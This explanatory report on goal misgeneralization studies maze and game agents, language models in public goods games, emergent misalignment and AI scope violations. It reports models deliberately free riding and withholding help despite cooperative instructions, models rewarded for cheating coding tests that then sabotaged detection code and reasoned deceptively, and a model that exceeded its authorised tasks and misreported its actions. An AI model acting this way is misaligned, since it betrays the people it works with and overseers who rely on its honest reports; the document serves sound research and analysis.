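An agent can also fail in a new setting because it no longer knows what to do. If the new community recorded contributions in an unfamiliar format and the agent began handing out penalties at random, the cause would be lost competence rather than a wrong goal. To exclude such cases, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, require that the system could still carry out the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little extra training, and that its behaviour there fits some other goal. The system need not represent that goal internally, so an agent that penalises non-contributors out of something like reflex could count.

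In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues suggested a way to measure whether a path through an environment is better explained by an agent heading for some goal or by a mechanical rule that responds to whatever is directly ahead. They tried this on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they had constructed to illustrate each kind of failure. The method gave the goal-seeking explanation a probability of 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random. The researchers warn that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

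The distinction matters because, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out, the usual remedies for incompetence can make the effects of a wrong goal worse. Suppose the penalising agent overlooks a quarter of all non-contributors. In the new community it penalises 45 free riders and 30 people who couldn't pay, for a reward of 45 − 60 = −15. When the developers improve its detection so that it overlooks nobody, it penalises 60 free riders and 40 people who couldn't pay, and its reward falls to 60 − 80 = −20.

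A badly specified reward is a different fault from a misgeneralised goal. If the developers had given the agent a reward of 1 for every non-contributor it penalised, whatever the reason, then penalising the sick would be what they had rewarded. Langosco and colleagues note that such an agent still scores highly on its reward, whereas an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes that developers can also choose an imperfect reward and then get an agent that doesn't pursue even that.

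It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a model learned the wrong goal from correct feedback or was rewarded for the wrong behaviour. InstructGPT, an early language model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when asked about stealing from a grocery shop. Shah and colleagues suspected that its training had included few harmful requests, so that the goal of giving informative answers fitted the training as well as the intended goal did. But the people rating its answers had been told to put helpfulness first, and may have rewarded advice like this. One of the developers guessed that the raters had been inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues left the question open.

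### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this problem experimentally, using simple video games. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 different levels, always with the coin at the far right, and then moved the coin. The agents still dodged the enemies and ran skilfully to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin.

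The agents did often pick up the coin, because it tended to be in their way. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a baseline agent got the coin 55.50% of the time and that a normally trained one did only 3.63% better, perhaps because it had learned to avoid getting killed or stuck. Someone who looked only at the scores might have concluded that the agents were trying to get the coin and sometimes failing.

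Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah and colleagues found that an agent could also learn to look for the coin anywhere if the coin's position varied within the last fifth of each training level. These results are encouraging for the penalising agent, which meets an exception in 1 percent of cases, but a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues is less so. They trained an agent to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When they trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a small region around the corner, going to the corner no longer worked reliably, but the agents still used location as a guide until the region was quite large. A few exceptions can be enough to correct a proxy goal, but the number needed varies.

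The researchers also found that a single CoinRun agent had learned two proxies. One part of its network chose moves, and another estimated how much reward was coming. The estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no significant difference to them. To test whether the agent was heading for the wall, the researchers made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept going right. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the estimates would have correctly ruled out the coin but mistaken the wall for the goal.

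Another game shows how a means can turn into an end. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was nearly always worthwhile. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it got stuck trying to reach the pictures of keys that showed how many it already had. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn about because the agent came across them more often than it received a reward. An agent that polices free riders could come to value imposing penalties in the same way, if penalties are frequent in training and cooperation improves later.

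### A bad partner, and a danger that has passed

In the most social of the early examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from one episode to the next. During training it often had an expert partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner and remember the route. It received a reward only for visiting the correct next sphere, not for following the partner, although part of its training involved predicting where the partner was.

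Shah and colleagues then paired the agent with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed that partner too, collected repeated penalties, and did much worse than an agent moving at random. It could see each penalty, so it had the information it needed to stop following and explore. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck near the edge of the map. This was a loss of competence, and it led to far fewer penalties because the agent was stuck.

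Every partner in the agent's training had been reliable, so nothing in that training required it to form a concept of a trustworthy partner. Following whoever was there worked as well as any other rule. The agent resembles a network trained only on players who could afford to pay.

In another example, the training did contain the information the agent needed. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each apple it gathered and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed a monster on contact but earned no reward. One version was trained in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always around. When tested for 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. Its training had rewarded it for apples and never for shields, but the preference for shields had reduced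 its reward too little for training to remove it.

The monsters were gone because the agent had destroyed them, so its own success had made its goal obsolete. The same could happen to the penalising agent even if it never moved to a poorer community. As it deters more free riders, people who can't pay make up a larger share of those it penalises. Suppose there are 1,000 non-contributors, of whom 990 are free riders and 10 can't pay. If the penalties work so well that only 15 free riders remain, the share of non-contributors who can't pay rises from 1 percent to 40 percent.

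Shah and colleagues found similar behaviour outside reinforcement learning. They gave a language model ten worked examples in which it had to ask for two unknown numbers before doing a sum. When they then asked it to work out 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?"

These examples don't show how common the failure is. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of theirs to produce it, and Langosco and colleagues also chose their games for that purpose. The agent with the bad partner is better evidence here, because it came from a project on learning from others and nobody built it to fail.

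### What 298 maze agents preferred

If several goals fit the training, it would help to predict which one an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with agents simple enough to train in large numbers. Each agent saw small mazes as pictures from above and moved through them to find an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step, and the episode ended after 200 steps.

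The three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goals, and the researchers trained one agent on each. They then trained copies of these agents on a second goal, which produced 96 more agents. Another 190 agents had some training in mazes that also contained a distracting object, which did not affect the reward. This made 298 agents in all.

The researchers put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They added a colour and two shapes that had never been a goal, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and ran each agent 100 times on every pair. No agent had been trained to choose between, say, a blue cross and a red ring, so it might have hesitated or chosen differently for each pair without any pattern.

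To look for a pattern, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, much as chess federations rate players. If preferences are coherent, the difference between two scores determines how often the agent picks one object over the other:

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Under this demanding requirement, an agent that prefers A to B by odds of 3 to 1, and B to C by 2 to 1, must prefer A to C by 6 to 1. The researchers fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the preferred object in the rest. The predictions were correct for 89.73 percent of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents' behaviour in unfamiliar mazes was therefore mostly consistent, even though their training had done nothing to make it so.

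Shape usually influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did. For example, an agent trained on a red cross mainly went for crosses. There were exceptions, such as an agent trained on a red diamond, which mainly went for red things. The cross had the most influence of any feature. Black had the least, perhaps because the maze walls were black.

Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a smaller experiment, where the agent preferred color to shape. It had learned to reach a yellow line, and when given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it took the gem 89 percent of the time. Both teams used the same training algorithm and similar networks. The results could differ because of how the objects looked on the screen or because of details of the networks. Either way, we can't assume that a new system will prefer shape.

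Early goals also had lasting effects. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, and it also came to prefer crosses. When the two goals shared a feature, training on the first could interfere with learning the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross developed a stronger preference for red, but a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained on red crosses from the start. For such pairs of goals, reversing the order of training could change the agent's final preferences.

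### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young then tried to predict these preferences from the training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers.

An object is a list of features $\phi$, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each it lacks. The ten hidden numbers are $w$, and a table of weights $S$ translates them into preferences, so that the object has the value $v=\phi\cdot Sw$. The table also records how easily the network learns about each feature and how far training on one feature spills over to another. The model agent reaches a lone goal object with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-v})$, and in each stage of training the simulation adjusts $w$ to increase

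$$J=p+\tau\,h(p)$$

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second, $h(p)$, measures uncertainty and is greatest when $p$ is one half, so it stops the value of the goal from rising for ever. The number $\tau$ sets how much uncertainty counts. $J$ is greatest when the value of the goal equals $1/\tau$, and if training continues to that point, its whole effect is a single update:

$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\frac{1/\tau-v}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi\rVert^{2}}\,S^{\top}\phi$$

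The fraction depends on the shortfall, which is the difference between the value the goal should have and the value it already has. If there is no spillover between features, the update divides the shortfall among the goal's features in proportion to how salient they are. This is close to the rule in the last section for a girl who learns when to complain about other children, and Brown and Young took inspiration from the same research on conditioning.

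In an invented example, $1/\tau$ is 1.5, red and diamond are equally salient, and cross is twice as salient as either. All values start at zero, so training on a red diamond starts with a shortfall of 1.5, which red and diamond share equally. If training then moves to a red cross, that object already has a value of 0.75 because it is red. Red gets a third of the remaining 0.75, and cross gets two thirds.

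| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Red cross | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The last row reproduces what the researchers saw. Diamond keeps its value although it doesn't appear in the second stage, red gains value, and cross gets only half the value it would have had without the first stage. With these numbers, the agent would slightly prefer a red diamond (1.75) to the red cross it trained on last (1.50).

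The full model uses the same 57 adjustable settings for all 298 agents. The next table compares it with simpler alternatives. The loss measures how far the predicted choices were from the real ones. The other columns give the share of clear preferences that each model got right, first over all episodes and then over only those in which the agent reached at least one object.

| Model | Loss | Right, all episodes (%) | Right, object reached (%) |
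|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 87.7 | 79.0 |
| The same, ignoring the order of training | 0.153 | 87.1 | 78.6 |
| The same, using only the last goal | 0.204 | 77.3 | 71.7 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | – | – |

Scores fitted separately to each agent's own behaviour had a loss of 0.092, the lowest that any set of scores could reach. The model's loss is almost four fifths of the way from that of guessing to this minimum. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, its loss on agents with two stages was 0.185, about half that of guessing.

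The second row of the table shows that a model that treats both stages as simultaneous does almost as well. What an agent has trained on therefore matters a great deal, and the order matters much less. Brown and Young accept that order explains only a small part of the variation, and suspect that their model doesn't yet describe it properly.

### From coloured shapes to free riders

If the same rule held for social concepts, the order of training could prevent the penalising agent from learning that ability to pay matters. Suppose its developers begin with examples of players who contributed nothing, without recording why, and "contributed nothing" reaches the full value of 1.5. They then notice the gap and add a second stage in which every target is marked as someone who could have paid. These players also contributed nothing, so their value is already 1.5. There is no shortfall, so "could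 have paid" gains no value, however many examples the developers add. Psychologists call this blocking. If both features had been present from the start and equally salient, each would have reached 0.75, and the agent would at least have been less inclined to penalise someone who couldn't pay.

The real effect would probably be weaker, because crosses did gain some value in the second stage and order mattered less overall than the formula implies. But the example suggests that more pictures of the right target may do little to fix a proxy goal, and that developers need cases where the proxy leads to the wrong answer. Several methods for keeping a system on its intended concept are based on this idea.

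Drawing conclusions about social concepts from mazes is a big extrapolation. Brown and Young used the same architecture and training algorithm for all their agents, and trained each agent only once, from a single random starting point. Their agents had seen nothing but mazes, whereas a language model is trained on text about excuses and intentions long before it is trained to act on them. "Could have paid" might therefore be as salient to a language model as a cross is to a maze agent. It would take experiments on language models to show whether they act on such distinctions.

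Free riding also has a different structure from a red cross. Colour and shape are both visible in a single picture, and in the model an agent adds up their values. A free rider is someone who contributed nothing and could have contributed. Neither fact alone is a reason for a penalty; most people who can afford to pay, for example, do pay. Brown and Young found that a version of their model with separate values for pairs of features predicted less well, but their mazes never contained a goal that depended on such a combination. Ability to pay is also often hidden, so an agent may have to infer it from what a player says and has done before. The agent could value the right thing and still penalise the wrong person because it misjudged what he could afford.

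## Whether language models act on the social concepts they have

Researchers can infer what a maze agent has learned only from how it moves, but they can also ask a language model questions. They can then compare its answers about free riding with what it does when it could gain by free riding. When the two don't match, the model may lack part of the concept, or it may have the concept but not use it when choosing what to do. It may also use the concept well in pursuit of a different goal.

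### A public goods game with a choice of rules

*Corrupted by Reasoning* had sets of seven agents, all running the same model, play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each round, every agent first chose one of two groups to join, then contributed up to 20 tokens to it. The experimenters multiplied each group's total contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. In one group, members could then spend up to 20 extra tokens on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent either gave another member 1 token or took 3 away. Members of the other group kept their extra tokens.

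If all seven agents join the same group, each token returns 1.6 / 7, or about 0.23, to the agent that contributed it, so an agent gains even more by keeping its tokens than in the four-player game, unless the others punish or reward. Each agent earns 52 tokens per round if all contribute fully and 40 if nobody contributes.

The first four models in the table answer directly, while the rest are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. In the third column, free riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

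| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Free riding (%) | Chose the group with sanctions (%) | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.71 | 0 | 99.6 | 46.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 0 | 58.9 | 41.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 0 | 98.5 | 45.71 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 0 | 97.5 | 48.07 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.57 | 29.5 | 70.5 | 36.95 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 0 | 100 | 41.47 |
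| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 7.2 | 42.9 | 43.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 51.4 | 47.6 | 43.49 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 69.3 | 28.0 | 39.83 |

People in the 2006 experiment that this one copied contributed an average of 18.3 tokens. The four ordinary models raised their contributions to a high level and kept them there. o1-mini's contributions fell towards zero as its agents left the group that had sanctions. At low and medium effort, o3-mini stayed close to 10 tokens whatever happened, while o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort swung between cooperating and withholding.

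The main finding is that reasoning models free ride more, but only three of the five did so to any great extent. The researchers ran two of those three, o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, only once each because they were expensive, and ran the other models five times. The firmest evidence therefore comes from o1-mini, which kept free riding when the researchers changed the size of the endowment, the cost of punishment and the multiplier. When they raised the multiplier to 2.5, which gave the group more to gain from cooperation, o1-mini still contributed only 1.43 tokens.

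o1-mini wasn't missing the concept, because it described its own plan as free riding. The researchers also had GPT-4o classify the reasons that agents gave for their contributions. Arguments for cooperation appeared in 91.5 percent of the reasons from the cooperative models and 28.1 percent of those from o1-mini. Deliberate free riding appeared in 0.1 and 28.3 percent. Stated reasons may not be the real causes of a choice, but here they match the play. The simplest reading is that o1-mini used the concept in pursuit of a different goal, its own tokens.

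The cooperative models relied more on rewards and less on punishment to enforce cooperation than people did. Human players used 1.66 punishments for every reward, while no model used more than 0.88. Rewards move tokens from one agent to another, but each punishment takes 4 tokens from the group. Without punishment, Llama's contributions should have earned each agent 40 + 0.6 × 18.71, or about 51.2 tokens per round. Its agents each earned about 4.4 tokens less because of punishment. At the reported ratio of punishments to rewards, they must have spent nearly all the rest of their sanctioning tokens on rewarding one another, in groups where nobody was free riding. At high effort, o3-mini punished so much that its agents earned less than if nobody had contributed.

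*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found a more basic failure with sanctions. In its four-player game, the models punished the wrong players, and sanctions did not increase cooperation at any model size tested. Retaliation can't explain this, because the models that most often punished the wrong players already did so in the first round, when there was no earlier punishment to retaliate for. The paper presents the result as a secondary observation that needs replication. If it replicates, the models may have failed to identify the free riders, or they may have identified them and punished someone else anyway. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking each model to name the free riders just before it assigns punishments.

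### How much reasoning explains

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* supports the link between reasoning and selfishness across four families of models. Each model played a single round with three other players and had to contribute everything or nothing. The experimenters doubled the contributions and shared them equally. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model contributed.

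| Ordinary model | Contributed | Reasoning counterpart | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | o1 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | The same, with extended thinking | 93 |

The last pair compares one model with its reasoning switched off and on, and the difference is small. This pair is the most informative because the two models in each of the other pairs also had different training, which could have changed what they aimed for as well as how long they reasoned.

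Making GPT-4o reason in steps did have a large effect. Its contribution rate fell from 96 percent with a single step to 33 percent with 15. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". So the extra steps gave it a goal as well as more reasoning.

In repeated games, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points over ten rounds, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free riding on them. But o1 contributed more over time in these groups, so it was not following a fixed rule of never contributing.

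More recent results suggest that differences in cooperation come from the developer's training rather than from reasoning. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The model's developer explained more of the variation than its size, generation or reasoning ability. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3 percent of the time with thinking and 39.8 percent without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5 percent of the time with thinking and 28.5 percent without it.

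Cooperation also changed from one generation to the next. It fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent among Google's Flash models. Some comparisons in the study are unfair because the strongest models played only against fixed strategies, once in each condition, while the smaller ones also played one another. Even so, the opposite trends suggest that results for one generation do not reliably predict results for the next.

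Two models with similar rates of cooperation can also cooperate for different reasons. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9 percent of the time in the first of ten rounds and never in the last, when its partner could no longer retaliate. It seems to have cooperated as a means to some other end. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 percent of the time in the last round. It may value cooperation for its own sake, or it may just not reason backwards from the end of the game. Affonso accepts that the experiment can't rule out the second explanation.

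Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after 92.8 percent of its partners' cooperative moves and 4.5 percent of their defections, as a conditional cooperator would. Because its partners were always able to cooperate, the test doesn't show whether the model would have excused a partner who couldn't.

### Misjudging the game or trying to win it

Some models destroy a shared resource because they misjudge how much use it can sustain. In common-resource games, players take from a shared pool that regrows if they leave enough in it. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that most groups of language models failed to preserve the resource in GovSim, a well-known test of this kind. The paper treats such overuse as a failure of coordination.

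*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B gave almost perfect answers when asked how much could safely be taken from a shared pool and how the pool regrew, yet emptied it within one or two rounds. In one game, three agents agreed to stay within the safe limit, initially $60 in total. By the second round, the pool had shrunk to $30 and the limit to $15, but each agent took what seemed a moderate $9, for a total of $27. They had the concept of a sustainable share, and apparently the motive to respect it, but didn't use it to recalculate their shares when the pool changed.

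Other models may free ride because they recognise the task as a textbook exercise. In one exchange printed in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), a model's reply began by calling the task a "Public Goods Game" and noting that a purely self-interested player would contribute nothing. The reply doesn't show that the model is selfish, since a student could write the same in an economics exam. The prompts in *Corrupted by Reasoning* named the game, asked agents for the best strategy when they chose a group, and listed each agent's rank in earlier rounds, which could suggest that the aim was to win.

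When the researchers rewrote the game as a community project, o1-mini's rate of free riding fell from 69.3 to 45.7 percent. They ran this version only once, and o1-mini still free rode far more than Llama did. So the wording may explain some of its behaviour, but probably not all of it.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested whether models respond to a game's payoffs or repeat what people are known to do in it. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points, and if the other refuses, both normally get nothing. People often refuse low offers as unfair. In a changed version, the second player received 40 points for refusing, so refusing any offer below 40 gave that player more points than accepting it. Of the 12 models tested, only one set its minimum acceptable offer at 40, and it was the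 only one trained to reason. Two others moved their minimum partway towards 40, and two moved theirs further away.

In the same study, swapping the order in which the prompt listed two actions reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. The swap changed neither the payoffs nor what was fair, so that model's cooperation can't have come mainly from a concept of fairness or from any goal that depended on the payoffs.

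### Withholding help that costs nothing

If free riders only want more tokens for themselves, they should have no reason to withhold help they can give without losing anything. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this with a game in which ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information and needed pieces from the others to finish their tasks. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept a copy. The instructions were to cooperate and maximise the revenue of the whole system.

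OpenAI's o3 completed only 16.9 percent as many tasks as a simple program that asked for everything it needed and sent everything requested. To find out why, the researchers automated half of the exchange. When the system answered every request automatically, o3 reached 94.9 percent, so it could complete the tasks. When the system made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, o3 reached 15.2 percent. GPT-5-mini and o3-mini showed the same pattern, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 90 percent when they only had to answer requests.

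The agents also wrote private notes each round, and those in the weaker groups described withholding as a deliberate strategy. A small bonus for each piece sent was enough to get some of these models to share. Yadav and colleagues conclude that the models understood the aim but didn't adopt it. The notes suggest that some agents treated the others as rivals, although their instructions were to work together.

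The evidence of unwillingness is weaker for o3-mini than for o3. In the ordinary game, o3-mini answered 94.6 percent of requests and reached 50.4 percent of the best possible result, but with automatic requests it reached only 17.2 percent. Being asked more often shouldn't make a partner share less, whether it is willing or not. Perhaps the many automatic requests, sent every round to every agent that held a missing piece, confused the model or distracted it from its own tasks.

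### Contributing when there is nothing to gain

Generous play can be just as poor a guide to a model's goal. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, had groups of six start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the total fell short of 120, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's savings with a probability that the prompt stated. An equal share of the target was 20 units. For a group that wants the highest average payoff, it is worth reaching the target only if the risk is above one half:

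$$40 - 20 > (1-p)\times 40 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

When the risk is zero, contributing costs the player and benefits nobody. The table gives the average contribution at zero risk, first with the ordinary instructions and then with a version that used neutral words and added that only the player's own final payoff mattered.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Selfish goal stated |
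|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 |

Neutral wording alone made little difference, so the stated goal must account for most of the change. Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite could evidently infer that contributing was pointless when given a goal that made this relevant.

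With the ordinary instructions, four of the five models contributed about 20 units whether the risk was 10 percent or 100 percent. In the original experiment, human groups reached the target in half of the games at 90 percent risk and in none at 10 percent. When the researchers asked in separate calls which plan paid better, Claude Haiku, Gemini Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly for each level of risk, but this barely affected their contributions. A very cautious player might still contribute at low risk, but caution can't explain contributing at zero risk.

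This is another case of models not using a concept, and it is easy to mistake for kindness. Huynh and colleagues suggest that models may default to an equal split because it is an obvious answer, or because developers trained them to do their share unless told otherwise. This habit can fail in mixed groups. Groups of six Gemini Flash-Lite agents always reached the target, but when a Qwen agent replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen tended to contribute nothing in the last round, and the Gemini agents had given exactly their share, so there was no surplus to cover the shortfall.

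### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers can also change a model's behavior by accident. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered a request for code with code that contained a security hole, without mentioning it. They then asked the model eight selected questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model almost never did. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

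*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. Since the code was identical, the model must have learned from the assistant's reason for writing it. Similarly, participants in Delton and colleagues' study judged men who had all brought back no food by why each had failed.

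Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar spread in 2025 without writing examples of bad conduct for the model to copy. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where those cheats worked. One cheat ended the program early so that the tests appeared to pass. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in settings unrelated to the tests. When asked about its goals, it produced deceptive reasoning in about half of its responses. When it worked on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 percent of attempts. Ordinary safety training then improved its answers in conversation but left much of the misconduct in longer tasks.

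Neither result suggests a missing concept, because a model couldn't give consistently malicious answers on many subjects without some representation of malice. The training seems instead to have changed what the model aims for. The sabotage is better evidence of this than the hostile answers, since a model can describe tyranny without trying to bring it about.

### Whether training selects a character

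One explanation is that a language model has learned to represent many kinds of character from the people and fictional figures in its training text, and that fine-tuning selects among them. A program with a hidden security hole is more likely to come from a malicious author than from a careful one. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model starts out treating a careful author as 1,000 times as likely as a malicious one, and that a malicious author is 10 times as likely to leave a hole without mentioning it. After three examples, the two are equally likely:

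$$\frac{1}{1000}\times 10^3 = 1$$

After six examples, the malicious author is 1,000 times as likely. But if the user asked for the security hole as course material, both authors would supply it, so the odds don't change. This would explain why the control had so little effect. Gradient descent doesn't literally calculate such odds, but it could favour the same character.

Several teams have looked for these characters in models' internal activity. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Wang and colleagues found a feature for a toxic character that both predicted and controlled emergent misalignment. Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on different kinds of bad material and found that the internal changes pointed in almost the same direction. Related experiments had produced emergent misalignment using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, so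 the effect doesn't depend on insecure code.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* goes further by intervening on this activity. It found a small set of directions, shared by four unrelated subjects, that the model had before any fine-tuning. When the researchers removed these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, broad misalignment fell from 27.7 percent to zero. When they added the directions to a model without such training, misalignment rose with the strength of the addition, up to 45.4 percent. Removing the directions from the weight updates instead had almost no effect, leaving misalignment at 26.6 percent.

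These results are good evidence that narrow training works through something the model had already learned, but it is less clear what. Directions that produce malicious answers could represent a kind of person, or they could represent harm, hostility or a general tendency to do the opposite of what is wanted.

The same paper found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased the broad misconduct. This is what one would expect if the bad data in every subject were evidence of the same character, and if variety made narrower explanations such as "write bad code" fit less well. A rival explanation, which doesn't involve characters, is that the misconduct is a by-product, because fine-tuning changes whatever parts of the network help with the narrow task and some of those parts also affect unrelated behaviour. If that were the whole explanation, the effect ought to have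 weakened, because each subject got less bad data.

Another proposal is that the broad solution is easier to learn. "Write insecure code and otherwise behave normally" and "be malicious" fit Betley's examples equally well, so which one the model learns depends on inductive bias. *Knowingly Wrong* reports an argument by Soligo and colleagues that training finds the broad rule more easily. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several training schedules to reach a narrower solution. They found no convincing case in which a model learned the task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. This account is compatible with the first one, since a character the model already has may be what makes the broad rule easy to learn.

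Zhang and colleagues also found that the same fine-tuned model might misbehave on one question and answer another well. The model's internal activity on each question before fine-tuning helped predict which questions it would answer badly. A character that took over the whole model should affect its answers more evenly. Perhaps some questions elicit the character more readily than others.

The title of *Knowingly Wrong* suggests another cause, training a model against its own beliefs. A model that knows a program is unsafe and learns to present it as safe may be learning to deceive. The security course fits this explanation too, because there the model isn't pretending that the program is safe. To test the explanations separately, researchers could train one model on false but harmless statements, such as wrong dates for minor battles, and another on harmful advice that is accurate. False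 statements would seem to be the cause if only the first model became broadly misaligned, and a malicious character would be the better explanation if only the second did.

Nobody seems to have run this kind of experiment on free riding. Researchers could fine-tune a model to keep its tokens in public goods games instead of contributing them, and test whether it also neglected its share of other joint work or lied about what it had done. They could train a second model to do the same in the same games, but tell it that everyone had agreed to play for themselves. If only the first model's behavior changed outside the games, it would have learned something about the kind of player who withholds, not just to keep its tokens.

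### Staying within what was authorised

Permission is also a social concept, and developers now rely on it whenever they let a model work alone. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release in October. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation.

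According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was also better at completing difficult tasks and less likely to stop short, a fault OpenAI calls model laziness. This improvement may be connected to how well the model stayed within scope. Jain said it was hard to balance staying within scope against pushing through obstacles.

Training could create this conflict in the same way that rare punishment makes stealing cookies worthwhile. In an invented example, an agent earns 1 point for finishing a task and nothing for stopping to ask, but loses 2 points instead if graders notice that it exceeded its authority. If it can finish a task only by exceeding its authority, going ahead earns more points on average than stopping whenever graders notice fewer than a third of such cases. Penalising laziness also discourages stopping to ask, unless the graders can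 tell a lazy stop from a proper one. OpenAI had not identified the cause when it announced its decision. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that the company planned to investigate and to keep using the underlying model for later versions.

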